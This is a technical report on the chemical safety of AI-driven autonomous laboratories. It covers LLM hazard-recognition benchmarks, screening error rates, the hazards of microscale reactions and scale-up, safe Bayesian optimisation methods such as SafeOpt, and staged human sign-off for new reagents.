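- ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions, includes 675 multiple-choice questions on toxicity and safety. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ran several models on them.
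- Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *LABSHIELD*, used a robot's cameras to record 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. Models had to spot hazards, judge the risk, and plan a safe action or refuse the task.
- Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LabOPBench*, collected 756 questions from real laboratory records, 21 of them about safety when preparing an experiment. Models get partial credit for incomplete answers.

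| Test | Results published | Best model | Score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabSafety Bench, identifying hazards | January 2026 | Several, all from 2025 or earlier | None above 70% | – |
| ChemBench, toxicity and safety | July 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.7% | – |
| LABSHIELD, overall safety score | March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 53.7 | 87.3 |
| LabOPBench, safety questions | October 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 46.9% | – |

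The scores aren't comparable because the tests use different questions and marking schemes. They also don't show whether models are improving. None of these tests includes Gemini 4 Argon, the model used in the October nitrogen campaign.

The abstract of *Safe-SDL* mentions an evaluation against LabSafety Bench, but the paper relies on the benchmark's published results and gives no scores of its own. Its conclusion that laboratories need safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement is reasonable, but the paper adds no new evidence about how often models are wrong. It also lists overheating caused by AI-recommended conditions among incidents in autonomous laboratories, without saying how many times or where this happened.

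In LABSHIELD, GPT-5.2 got 76.4% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 92.0% for trained people, but the gap was much wider when it had to find hazards and plan for itself. In the more dangerous scenes, it underestimated the risk 32.9% of the time, compared with 5.5% for people. GPT-5.2 had also helped to write the tasks, which might have given it an advantage.

GPT-5.2 raised many false alarms as well as missing hazards. It identified about 61% of the hazard patterns that the experts had listed, but only about 26% of the patterns it named were on their list. *PolyReal* (2026), a test of polymer science tasks, gives an example from another OpenAI model, o3. The model correctly identified a fire risk in a picture of a laboratory with large bottles of solvent left on the bench, but it also cited as evidence a heating mantle and a relief valve that weren't in the picture.

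Low scores on LabOPBench partly reflect strict marking. Five participants with PhD-level training averaged 45.9% on a 100-question subset, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%. The safety section is too small to rank models with confidence, but Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score on the whole test and only 36.9% on the safety questions, behind GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3. A laboratory shouldn't assume that the model with the highest overall score is also the best safety reviewer.

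Li and colleagues also had experts classify the mistakes of the three strongest models. In about 7% of cases, the model had applied a common laboratory rule instead of using the evidence. That share is small, but such mistakes are especially worrying for new chemistry, where common rules are least likely to hold.

All four tests mostly cover hazards that experts already know about, so they can't show how well a model would predict a dangerous reaction between two untried ingredients. Many of the questions also depend on photographs, which may make them harder than reviewing a written list of reagents. Models could therefore do better at a text-only review than their LABSHIELD and LabOPBench scores suggest.

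The most relevant evidence on novelty comes from *onepot-Bench 0*, which tested whether models refuse requests involving controlled drugs. Some models that could tell established controlled substances from harmless ones did poorly with unfamiliar relatives of the controlled ones. The paper suggests that they may have memorised which substances are controlled without understanding what makes them harmful. Although the test concerned misuse, the same weakness would matter for accidents, because a reviewer needs to recognise unfamiliar relatives of known dangerous reagents.

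The two campaigns in which language models proposed the chemistry support the same conclusion, since in each the model missed a possible reaction between ingredients in its own plan. Neither campaign was designed to test hazard review, and two cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

### What a screen would catch

To see what these error rates could mean in practice, suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them hazardous. A screen using one or more of these methods catches 90% of the hazardous proposals and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 safe ones.

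If 10 of 1,000 proposals are hazardous, a screening tool that detects 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of safe proposals would catch 9 hazardous proposals, miss 1, and raise about 50 false alarms. If the proposals involve novel chemistry and detection falls to 50%, the tool would miss 5 hazardous proposals and still raise about 50 false alarms.

| | 90% detection | 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
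| Hazardous proposals caught | 9 | 5 |
| Hazardous proposals missed | 1 | 5 |
| False alarms | About 50 | About 50 |
| Flagged proposals that are really hazardous | 15% | 9% |
| Proposals passed as safe that are hazardous | About 1 in 940 | About 1 in 190 |

Without a screen, 1 in 100 proposals would be hazardous. The better screen reduces that risk more than ninefold among the proposals it passes, while the weaker one only about halves it. With either screen, the reviewer gets a similar set of nearly 60 flagged proposals, most of them harmless, and cannot tell from them that the screen has become less reliable.

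An average detection rate can also hide the problem. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 proposals are novel and contain 5 of the 10 hazards. If the screen catches 90% of the familiar hazards and 50% of the novel ones, it will catch 7 of the 10 on average. A laboratory that recorded only the overall rate of 70% wouldn't know that most of the missed hazards were among the novel proposals.

Both columns of the table use an assumed hazard rate of 1% of proposals, whether or not the chemistry is novel. If 3% of novel proposals were hazardous, a screen that detects half of them would miss 15 hazardous proposals in every 1,000 novel ones instead of 5.

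A second screen helps only if it catches hazards that the first one misses. Two screens that each catch half of the hazards would together miss a quarter of them if their errors were unrelated, but would still miss half if they always missed the same ones. Databases, compatibility charts, trained predictors and language models all depend heavily on the published record, so they are likely to miss some of the same hazards. Probably none of them would have caught the hydrogen cyanide in 2015.

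Calorimetry is more useful as a second check because its errors have different causes. A laboratory could use the similarity score to identify unfamiliar proposals and scan all of them, even those the other methods passed. Scanning the 100 novel proposals in the example would take one instrument a little over five days. The scans would find many of the mixtures that can overheat, but not those that release a toxic gas without much heat. Someone would also still have to make the first few milligrams of each mixture without knowing how it behaves.

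## Does working at very small scale make open choice safe enough?

A well in a plate is a good place to make the first sample of an untested mixture. A 100-microlitre reaction (about two drops) with 10 micromoles of each ingredient can make about 4 milligrams of a typical drug-like molecule, roughly enough for a calorimetry scan.

This suggests a simple way to allow open choice, which is to let the agent try almost anything as long as it works in a well, where little can go wrong. Milder versions of the argument are common, and the physics of heat supports them. SPT Labtech's *Accelerating Medicinal Chemistry with Nanoliter-scale Automation*, a page by an equipment maker, says that miniaturisation reduces the volume of hazardous material in each experiment. Science in School's *Little wonder*, an article for teachers, lists improved safety as the first benefit.

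### Heat in a well and in a flask

Take a reaction whose ingredients are at 0.1 moles per litre and which releases 500 kilojoules per mole. Warming a litre of a typical organic mixture by 1 °C takes about 2 kilojoules. If no heat escaped, the mixture would warm by

(0.1 × 500) / 2 = 25 °C.

Volume cancels out of this calculation because a larger batch produces more heat but also has more liquid to absorb it. Volume does affect the total energy released and how easily heat escapes.

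| Volume | Temperature rise with no heat loss | Energy released | Surface per unit volume, compared with 1 litre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 microlitres | 25 °C | 5 joules | 22 times as much |
| 10 millilitres | 25 °C | 500 joules | 5 times as much |
| 1 litre | 25 °C | 50 kilojoules | The same |

The last column assumes vessels of the same shape. A litre is 10,000 times the volume of the well, so a one-litre vessel is about 22 times as wide (the cube root of 10,000) and has about 1/22 as much surface per millilitre. In *Exotherms in a plant require more than ice to avoid disaster*, Chemjobber notes that a 20-millilitre vial cools in seconds, while an 8,000-litre reactor takes many hours.

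Etchells reports in *Why Reactions Run Away* that ordinary laboratory glassware loses 3 to 6 watts per kilogram for each degree that a mixture is warmer than its surroundings, while a 2,500-litre reactor typically loses 0.5. If the example reaction released its heat evenly over an hour, the mixture would settle about 2 to 5 °C above its surroundings in glassware, but in the reactor it would be about 16 °C warmer by the end of the hour. In practice, the reactor mixture would get hotter than that, because a reaction typically runs two to three times faster for every 10 °C rise.

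A well cools faster than larger vessels. If it loses heat at the same rate per square centimetre as a one-litre flask, it will shed about two thirds of its extra heat within half a minute. A very fast reaction that releases 5 joules could still warm the well by nearly 25 °C, but that is only enough energy to lift a half-kilogram weight by a metre.

The example is also fairly extreme. ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a booklet from the Swiss chemical industry's safety commission, gives typical heats of reaction of 55 kilojoules per mole for neutralising hydrochloric acid and 560 for adding hydrogen to a nitro compound. Most reactions in a dilute well would therefore warm it by much less than 25 °C, even if no heat escaped.

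The calculation depends on the solvent, which absorbs most of the heat. ESCIS estimates that an undiluted, highly energetic compound could heat itself by about 1,000 °C if it decomposed. Laboratories often evaporate the solvent from a plate before they test the products, which removes this protection. Four milligrams of such a compound would still release only about 8 joules, so one dry well is a small hazard, but scraping the contents of many dry wells into one vial would be dangerous.

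### Hazards that don't shrink with the well

Some substances are harmful in tiny amounts. Levothyroxine, a common thyroid medicine, works at a daily dose of about 0.1 milligrams, so 4 milligrams of an equally potent new compound would be about 40 daily doses. An agent looking for drug-like molecules is more likely than most agents to make a potent compound, and nobody will have tested it for toxicity.

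Gas adds up across a plate. If each well releases 10 micromoles, one well gives off about a quarter of a millilitre at room temperature. A plate of 384 wells gives off

384 × 10 = 3,840 micromoles,

or about 92 millilitres. Mixed evenly into an unventilated enclosure of one cubic metre, that is 92 parts per million. Workplace limits for the more toxic gases are often below 10.

The peptide reagents DIC and Oxyma are less alarming. When they are mixed in equal proportions, less than 1% of the Oxyma produces hydrogen cyanide in 20 hours. A full plate at 10 micromoles per well would therefore release less than a millilitre of the gas, or under 1 part per million in the same enclosure, compared with a recommended short-term limit of 4.7 parts per million in the United States. Small scale makes this hazard manageable for one plate, but ten plates waiting overnight for an instrument could exceed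 the limit if the ventilation failed.

Reducing the reaction volume doesn't reduce the pressure either. If a reaction released a quarter of a millilitre of gas into a sealed well with a tenth of a millilitre of empty space, the pressure would rise by more than two atmospheres. The plate's seal would probably leak first, releasing the gas into the enclosure and possibly splashing liquid into neighbouring wells.

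The wells also share a waste stream. Maria Lab, which ran both language-model campaigns, works mainly with reactions of 10 to 100 microlitres and was running 12,000 a week in October 2025, according to Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025). That makes 0.12 to 1.2 litres of reaction mixture a week, not counting rinsing solvent. If most of it goes into one container, the laboratory has a bench-scale mixture that nobody designed, possibly including substances that were never combined in a well.

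Stock solutions are another exception. To put 10 micromoles into each of 384 wells, a robot might take 20 microlitres per well from a stock at 0.5 moles per litre. That requires nearly 8 millilitres of stock, containing at least 384 times as much reagent as any well, at five times the concentration. If the reagent released 500 kilojoules per mole when it decomposed, the stock could warm by 125 °C, compared with 25 °C in a well.

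HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, warns that a reactive material can decompose slowly in storage and warm up until it explodes, even in a small transport package. Eight millilitres would probably lose heat too quickly for that to happen, but the supplier's bottle or a waste container might not.

Someone has to assess a new reagent before it arrives, however little of it goes into each well. *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (National Research Council, 2011) tells researchers to examine the safety data sheet of every unfamiliar chemical. Reading the sheet takes as long for a milligram as for a kilogram, so miniaturisation does not shorten this step.

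### Why scale-up is the dangerous step

An interesting result in a well usually leads to a larger reaction. OpenAI notes that very small experiments can produce misleading results that disappear at a larger scale, and that chemists usually repeat the work at bench scale before publishing it, as they did for the Chan–Lam coupling. They also need more material to isolate and identify an unexpected product. An agent that freely chooses the chemistry in wells will therefore generate requests for larger reactions, many involving poorly understood mixtures.

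Running those mixtures in a well will have given little warning, because a well loses heat so quickly that a strongly heat-releasing reaction can look almost the same as a mild one. Etchells says reactions that seemed to release little heat in the laboratory, or even needed heating, can warm up substantially at full scale.

Etchells also describes an explosion in a process vessel that held an unstable material. In published laboratory tests, the material had decomposed at between 270 and 299 °C. After the explosion, investigators found that it would decompose at 153 °C at plant scale. Subtracting the traditional safety margin of 100 °C from the laboratory figures would have allowed temperatures of 170 to 199 °C.

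Scaling up from a well to a flask is a much smaller step than scaling up to a factory, but going from 100 microlitres to 10 millilitres is still a 100-fold increase. The University of Illinois advises researchers to start hazardous reactions small and increase the scale by no more than threefold at a time, watching for warning signs. At that rate, it takes at least five steps to reach 10 millilitres and nine to reach a litre.

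The Illinois guidance allows bigger increases in scale for "more mundane reactions", such as one common way of forming amides. An unfamiliar reaction can't qualify. Under the guidance, researchers should also return to a small scale if any reagent or condition changes. An agent that changes the recipe every round would have to start small again each time, and a laboratory in a hurry may be tempted to treat the new recipe as close enough to the last one.

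Chemists also need to measure gas before they scale up. A quarter of a millilitre of gas from one well is easy to miss, but the same reaction in a litre of solution would release 2.4 litres. Pharmaceutical Processing World, a trade publication, recommends measuring the rate and volume of gas alongside the heat where necessary. It also notes that reactions producing vapour are easier to control than those producing a gas that won't condense.

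### A quantity limit that the students didn't know

The 2010 explosion that injured a graduate student at Texas Tech University followed a decision to scale up. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) report *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams for the energetic compounds their groups made. They told some students and assumed that senior students would tell the rest. None of the students CSB interviewed knew of a strict limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

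The injured student and a junior colleague needed material for several tests and worried that separate batches would differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once. No written rule required them to ask the professors, and they didn't. A precaution had worked with small amounts, and they assumed it would also work with the larger batch.

About three years earlier, the groups had a warning when another student mixed up units and made 30 grams of an energetic material. The professor found out at a group meeting and immediately divided it into smaller portions. Nobody reported the incident outside the research groups. The student who was later injured had seen the professor's reaction, but the limit was still not written down.

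An autonomous laboratory could repeat this sequence without anyone being reckless. Its tests also use up material, and an agent has a good reason to make one large batch or combine several wells to keep the data consistent.

After the accident, a panel of experts recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams, based on US Navy guidelines under which this amount could injure someone but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors didn't accept that risk and set their own limit at 50 milligrams, which a university committee recorded. The limits differed tenfold because the two groups would tolerate different degrees of injury, so a competent person has to take responsibility for choosing the number.

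The 50-milligram limit also shows why the rule can't apply only to individual wells. At 4 milligrams each, 13 dry wells of a similarly hazardous compound would exceed the limit, and a full 384-well plate would hold about 1.5 grams.

The CSB also criticised the university for modelling its safety plan on a federal laboratory standard that mainly covers exposure to harmful chemicals and hardly addresses fires and explosions. That emphasis is roughly right for a plate of tiny reactions, where toxicity is the main remaining hazard, but not once somebody scales up.

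At the CSB's request, the American Chemical Society wrote *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (*American Chemical Society issues guidelines for safer research laboratories*, 2013). Under this guidance, a laboratory should treat a large increase in scale as at least a modification of its work, even if the recipe stays the same.

### What a rule on scale must contain

A maximum volume per well is easy to write and enforce, but it controls only some of the hazards.

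| Hazard | Effect of using small wells | What the rule has to limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from a reaction | Strong protection while the mixture is dilute | Concentration as well as volume |
| Explosive solids | Limits the energy in each well | The total on a plate, and any drying or combining of wells |
| Gas | Less gas per well, but the same pressure if the well is sealed | The total from all plates in an enclosure, with ventilation to match |
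| Toxic products | Little protection if the product is potent | The kinds of product that the enclosure can safely contain |
| Stock solutions and suppliers' bottles | Smaller stocks, but far more than any well holds | The amount and concentration in storage |
| Waste | Less per reaction, but it accumulates | Which leftovers may share a container |

With these limits in place, a laboratory could reasonably let an agent try dilute combinations of reagents the laboratory already stocks and has reviewed, without first measuring the heat each mixture releases. This would give the agent a lot of freedom, since even a short reagent list allows thousands of mixtures. A reviewer would still have to check for toxic gases and for leftovers that react in the waste. Small scale gives much less reason to let an agent order a new reagent without review, because the reagent still arrives in a full bottle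 and its products may be toxic even in tiny amounts.

The rule also has to count combining wells, concentrating a solution and repeating a reaction in a flask as scale-up. Each of these steps needs its own approval, based on heat and gas measurements if the chemistry is unfamiliar. A laboratory can grant that approval in stages, each with a higher quantity limit.

Kent State University's *Risk Assessment*, which is guidance for human chemists, says that the people who run laboratories need to limit quantities of highly hazardous materials. CSB adds that laboratories should define how to depart from a limit, and gives the US Department of Energy's rules on explosives as an example. A contractor who wants an exemption must ask in writing, an experienced engineer reviews the request, and an approved request must include plans for controlling any new risks. An autonomous laboratory could apply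 the same procedure to its agent by having the software refuse any quantity above the limit until a named person approves it.

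## Can an algorithm widen its own safe limits?

The quantity limits in the previous section rise only when a named person approves. Software could instead raise a limit itself, a little at a time, using the results of experiments it has run. Computer scientists call this safe exploration, or safe Bayesian optimisation when the software uses the kind of optimiser that chemists already use to improve yields.

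*A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) distinguishes safe optimisation, where every experiment must respect the limits with high probability, from constrained optimisation, where only the final recipe must. A search could therefore succeed at constrained optimisation even if two experiments boiled over before it found a good recipe.

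If chemists already know the limits, the software can check each experiment before running it, as *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) points out. The problem is harder when nobody has located the limit yet.

### SafeOpt, step by step

The best-known method is SafeOpt, from *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015). Suppose a laboratory runs an approved reaction at 60 °C and wants to know how much hotter it can go. The safety measurement is the margin, which is how many degrees the mixture's peak temperature stays below a limit that chemists have set. The margin must not fall below zero.

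SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation for every untried setting. The standard deviation is small near settings that the laboratory has tested and grows further away. The program then works as follows:

1. People supply a starting set, which contains at least one experiment they already know to be safe.
2. For each candidate, the program calculates an upper and a lower bound on the safety measurement. These lie a chosen number of standard deviations above and below the prediction.
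3. The program adds a candidate x′ to the safe set if some point x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h. Here l(x) is the lower bound at x, d is the distance between the two points, h is the safety threshold, and L is the most that the measurement can change per unit of distance.
4. Within the safe set, the program looks for candidates that might be the best one, and for candidates where a good result would bring new points into the set.
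5. It runs whichever of these candidates it is most uncertain about, updates the model, and returns to step 2.

Step 4 is how the program balances improving the result against enlarging the set. It never runs anything outside the set.

Now suppose that the lower bound on the margin at 60 °C is 12 degrees, and that the margin can shrink by at most 1.5 degrees for each degree of extra heating. The threshold is zero, so the program can move by a distance d as long as

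12 − 1.5 × d ≥ 0,

which gives d = 8. The laboratory may run the reaction at up to 68 °C.

The table continues the example. It assumes that the margin really shrinks by only 0.5 degrees per degree and that the lower bound at each tested temperature is 1 degree below the true margin.

| Temperature tested | Lower bound on the margin | Largest permitted move | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 12 | 8 | 68 °C |
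| 68 °C | 8 | 5.3 | 73.3 °C |
| 73.3 °C | 5.3 | 3.6 | 76.9 °C |
| 76.9 °C | 3.6 | 2.4 | 79.3 °C |

The steps shrink by a third each time, so the program approaches 84 °C and never tries anything hotter. The true limit in this example is 86 °C, and the program stays at least two degrees below it because its measurements are uncertain.

### Enlarging first, optimising afterwards

The original SafeOpt uses one measurement for both performance and safety. That suits some problems, but a chemist wants a high yield and a wide temperature margin, which are different quantities on different scales. StageOpt, from *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), handles them separately. In its first stage, the program ignores performance and runs the most uncertain experiments that could enlarge the safe set. Once it has learned enough or used up the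 experiments set aside for this stage, it searches for the best result within the set.

In a chemistry laboratory, the first stage would need only temperature and pressure readings, so the robot could skip the slower analysis of the products. But the program may run many experiments to map safe conditions that give a useless yield.

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues used StageOpt to choose electrical stimulation settings for patients with spinal cord injuries. They report that it explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found better settings. This is a demanding test of safety, but patients' discomfort tends to change gradually with the settings, while chemical hazards can change abruptly.

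Neither program can find a better recipe if unsafe conditions separate it from the starting conditions. Some known reactions have this problem. When a robot gradually adds a reagent to a very cold mixture, hardly anything happens. At a moderate temperature, the reagent can build up and then react all at once. At a higher temperature, it may react as fast as it is added, which is safer. A program that started at a low temperature would stop at the edge of the dangerous range, and could reach the higher temperatures only if people gave it a starting point there.

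### What the guarantee depends on

SafeOpt has a mathematical proof that, if its assumptions hold, every experiment in the search will be safe with probability at least 1 − δ, where the laboratory chooses δ. But the proof requires wide bounds. For δ = 0.05, the formula in the 2015 paper would put the bounds more than 200 standard deviations from the prediction by the tenth experiment, even with modest values for its other terms. A program with such wide bounds would hardly ever enlarge its safe set.

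Programmers therefore use narrower bounds. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that they know of no earlier implementation that used the proven bounds. Most used a constant instead, usually two standard deviations, so the safety guarantee no longer held. In numerical experiments, the true function went outside these narrower bounds even in fairly easy cases.

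Newer formulas give proven bounds that are nearly as narrow. However, they require an upper limit on a number that roughly describes how irregular the unknown function may be. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this limit from what they know about a process, and found that a wrong value led to significant safety violations.

Their alternative, LoSBO, uses the statistical model only to choose interesting experiments. It judges safety from the measurements, the largest possible measurement error, and the maximum slope L. If a sensor shows a margin of 13 degrees and can be wrong by at most 1, the pessimistic margin is 12, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before. LoSBO is easier to trust because an engineer can check the assumed limits on error and slope. It performed well on synthetic functions, which are mathematical stand-ins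 for real experiments. Other versions, such as the one in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), a study of small drones, drop the maximum slope and rely on the model's own bounds.

The safety of LoSBO then depends on L. If the margin shrinks by 2 degrees per degree instead of 1.5, the run at 68 °C could exceed the limit by 4 degrees. A thermal runaway is much worse, because raising the starting temperature by one or two degrees can raise the highest temperature by a hundred degrees or more, and no sensible value of L covers that.

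Chemists can avoid part of this problem by measuring how fast the reaction produces heat instead of how hot it gets. If the heat output is now a ninth of what the cooling system can remove, and it at most triples every 10 °C, the laboratory has about 20 °C to spare. This estimate fails if a different reaction, such as the decomposition of an ingredient, starts within those 20 degrees. A calorimetry scan can show roughly where that would happen, so a person could use one to set a temperature limit before the program starts.

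Other methods make no assumption about how smoothly the hazard changes, but they allow a fixed rate of unsafe trials. At a rate of 1%, a laboratory could expect up to about four unsafe wells on each 384-well plate. That might be acceptable for minor overheating but not for a toxic gas.

### Why a new reagent is different

Temperature and concentration suit this method because they are numbers. The step from 60 °C to 68 °C is 8 degrees, and a laboratory can always take a smaller one. Reagents have no such scale. Water and hydrogen peroxide differ by one oxygen atom, but only hydrogen peroxide can decompose and release a lot of heat.

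The distance between two reagents could be defined as one minus the fingerprint similarity that chemists use to compare molecules. Suppose that two reagents have a similarity of 0.9 and that their safety margins differ by 30 degrees. The maximum slope is then at least 30 / 0.1 = 300 degrees per unit of distance. Starting from a reagent whose safety margin has a lower bound of 12 degrees, the program could move a distance of at most 12 / 300 = 0.04, so it could try only reagents with a similarity of at least 0.96. Very few molecules are that alike, so almost none would be permitted. Assuming a smaller slope would permit more reagents but make the safety guarantee false.

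Which substances count as close also depends on the hazard. Dimethyl sulfoxide and dimethylacetamide are similar enough as solvents that the Chan–Lam team could replace one with the other, but the team made the change because it expected the two to behave differently with strong oxidants. A laboratory would need a separate measure of distance for each kind of hazard, and probably for each substance already in the vessel.

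For a new reaction class, the laboratory also has no experiment that it knows to be safe to start from. Published conditions are a weak substitute, since even a change of hot plate moved the boundary of the gold nanorod synthesis in the SPACESHIP experiments. People could create a starting point by running one dilute reaction in a well after measuring its heat, but they would then have judged the new chemistry themselves, which was supposed to be the algorithm's job.

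A new additive in an approved reaction is an easier case because the laboratory already has a safe starting point, the same reaction without the additive. The additive's concentration is a number, and chemists can estimate the maximum temperature rise per unit of concentration from the energy the additive could release. If that energy is at most 500 kilojoules per mole, each 0.01 moles per litre adds at most 2.5 °C in a typical organic solvent. With a margin of 12 °C, the program could go up to nearly 0.05 moles per litre.

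This estimate covers only the additive's own heat. It fails if the additive is a catalyst that makes something else in the vessel decompose, as a pinch of manganese dioxide does with hydrogen peroxide. It also doesn't account for toxic gases unless the enclosure has a sensor for them. Someone still has to approve the reagent before it arrives. Nobody appears to have tested the approach in an autonomous laboratory, but it would let software take over some routine work after a person has reviewed a reagent.

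### Do molecular descriptors solve the problem?

Descriptors are numbers that represent a substance's properties, such as its size or how strongly it attracts electrons. They let a program generalise from one substance to another. In *Anubis*, Hickman, Tom and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps when some combinations of ingredients fail for reasons nobody knows in advance.

One of their tests used an earlier computer screening of perovskites, a family of crystals used in solar cells. Combining 11 molecular ions, 29 metals and 4 halogens gave 1,276 candidates. Only 111 were stable, and 7 of those also had the right electronic properties. The optimiser had to find one of the 7. It used descriptors of each ingredient's shape and electronic structure, and after each attempt it learned whether the combination was stable.

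| Strategy | Share of all combinations tried | Share of those that were unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13.6% | 89.7% |
| Only combinations with an estimated chance of stability above 50% | 4.1% | 74.8% |
| Only combinations with an estimated chance of stability above 80% | 5.8% | 78.5% |

Random choice took about 174 attempts, with roughly 156 failures, while the 50% rule took about 52, with roughly 39 failures. This large reduction is good evidence that descriptors carry useful information about substances a program hasn't tried.

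This test is poor evidence that such algorithms could keep a laboratory safe. Even when the program accepted only combinations that it rated more than 80% likely to be stable, most of them were unstable. Some of these failures may come from the earliest attempts, when the program had hardly any data, but its estimates were probably also far too optimistic. The test was of crystal stability, and dangerous reactions might be easier or harder to predict. Hazards are also usually rarer than instability was here, so the program would fail less often but have fewer examples to learn from.

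### Learning limits from failures

Hickman and colleagues assume that breaking a limit is "inconvenient rather than catastrophic", which is reasonable because they weren't trying to make a safe optimiser. If a coupling gives no product, the laboratory has used up a well but still gets a data point. The failures in the nitrogen campaign's first round, for instance, led chemists to the incompatible pair.

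Methods that learn only whether an experiment worked need failures, because such results give no sign that a limit is close. SafeOpt instead depends on a measurement that worsens gradually as the limit approaches. To explore safely, a laboratory therefore needs a graded warning for each hazard, such as a temperature, pressure or gas concentration. SPACESHIP used failed syntheses to map the conditions under which gold nanomaterials form, but it did not map which conditions were safe.

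Learning from failures can also steer a search towards the limit. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* finds that in every real-world problem it analysed, the best solution lay on the boundary between designs that work and designs that don't. It therefore proposes a search that concentrates on the boundary. This is sensible for a laboratory that loses only a little time when an experiment fails. But if the boundary separates a controlled reaction from a runaway one, the laboratory should keep its experiments away from it.

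More caution about each experiment doesn't always reduce the total number of failures. In another test, Hickman and colleagues used data on 270 possible cancer-drug molecules, some of which chemists had failed to make. Machine learning filled in the missing results. A program that ignored the risk of failure found the best molecule after trying about 7.6% of them, and 32.8% of its attempts failed. The most cautious strategy cut the failure rate to 19.9% but tried 16.2% of the molecules, so it had about 9 failures, compared with 7 for the program that ignored risk. A laboratory that limits only the risk per experiment could end up with more accidents over a whole campaign.

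The two approaches can work together. Software could learn freely from low yields while a separate rule, based on heat and pressure, limits which experiments it may run.

### How far chemistry has adopted these methods

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation is now common in chemistry. The review *Bayesian optimization for chemical reactions* (2026) covers its use on high-throughput plates, in automated flow reactors and in larger processes. Applications that learn a hazard limit during the search are much harder to find, and several recent papers that appear relevant are about something else.

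*Adaptive boundary constraint in Bayesian optimization* (2025) adjusts the limits of a reaction search as results come in, but it does so to avoid futile experiments, which made up half of those the standard method chose. *Synergizing Physically Constrained MCMC and Chemical-Informed Gaussian Processes for Reaction Network Discovery* (2026) includes a "safety assessment" of a reaction that adds oxygen to styrene, a common industrial chemical, but the assessment is based on the yield of each experiment, so a program could pass it while overheating the vessel.

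Hazard is more central to *Autonomous optimization of continuous-flow diazo intermediates synthesis* (2026). The platform makes diazo compounds, which are useful but unstable, in a microfluidic reactor while an optimiser adjusts settings such as the temperature. According to the abstract, continuous flow keeps the compounds under control. A flow reactor holds only a small amount of material at any moment, so the equipment provides much of the protection whatever the optimiser does.

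Process engineering, which deals with the running of whole plants, is further ahead. *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering* (2025) adapts SafeOpt and several related methods to the field, and says that understanding of how well they work there is still limited. The 2026 bioprocess paper describes another method, tested on a reactor that uses light to grow microorganisms. It broke fewer limits than the alternatives but did not meet the standard that every experiment must be safe. All of these methods adjust the settings of a known process without adding a substance.

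### The Safe-SDL proposal

An algorithm like SafeOpt can calculate a new limit, but other software has to enforce it. *Safe-SDL* is the most detailed recent design for such software.

Besides its constraints and its filter on commands, the paper proposes a mandatory routine for every physical action, modeled on database transactions. The planner submits a request, and the system logs it with the reasoning behind it. The system then reserves the equipment, so that two programs can't issue conflicting commands, and records the current sensor readings. Next it simulates the whole action, because a mixture could overheat briefly and still finish at an acceptable temperature. If the simulation stays within the constraints, the robot goes ahead, but it stops if the readings differ too much from the prediction. Finally, the system checks that the result matches the request.

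That last check is only as reliable as the instrument it uses. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis that produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish the two, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. This was mainly a scientific failure, but a laboratory must correctly identify what is in its vessels before it can check the contents against a list of incompatible substances.

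| Part of the proposal | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Operating domain written as constraints | A general form, adapted from self-driving cars, with examples of the limits it could hold |
| Filter on commands | A mathematical proof, provided that the equations for the reaction are accurate |
| Checks before execution | Similar features in existing laboratory software, and one illustrated case of a prevented runaway |
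| A domain that the system enlarges itself | A direction for future research |

The prevented runaway, in which a simulation predicted a temperature spike, is weaker evidence than it looks. *Safe-SDL* calls it a documented intervention but doesn't name the reaction or give any measured temperatures. The paper is version 1.0 and leaves results from real deployments to later versions. It also proposes useful measures, such as incidents per hour of operation and the share of safe actions the system blocks, but reports no values for them.

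The last row of the table matters most for a laboratory that wants its software to widen its own limits. *Safe-SDL* says that fixed domains restrict the exploration autonomous laboratories are meant to do. It suggests keeping wide margins where the system has little data and narrowing them as evidence accumulates, which is close to what SafeOpt does with temperature. The *Safe-SDL* roadmap puts adaptive boundaries two to four years after the work begins.

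The paper also suggests that a system might transfer what it has learned about one reaction class to a related class, and it calls for research into when such a transfer would be valid. Researchers would need to judge how similar the hazards of two reaction classes are, which they can't yet do reliably even for two reagents.

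## How does staged expansion with human sign-off work, and how reliable is the sign-off?

Software can raise a temperature limit a few degrees at a time, but people still have to decide whether to allow a new reagent or reaction class into the laboratory. In staged expansion, they make that decision in steps. A named, competent person signs off on a small amount of work with the new chemistry, then uses the results to help decide whether to permit more.

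### From a request to a grant

The process usually begins when the agent proposes an experiment that the approved list doesn't cover, and the software opens a request instead of sending the experiment to the robot. A chemist may also request a reagent or ask to repeat an interesting well in a flask. A stalled search can also prompt a request, since better options may lie outside the list.

The request has to contain enough evidence for a reviewer to judge it:

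- the exact substance or reaction, the supplier, the range of conditions and the reason for wanting it
- a hazard search covering everything the substance will touch, including in the waste bottle
- an estimate of the energy it could release, with a measurement if the estimate is high
- the quantity in each well, on each plate and in storage
- a plan for quenching the reaction and disposing of the waste

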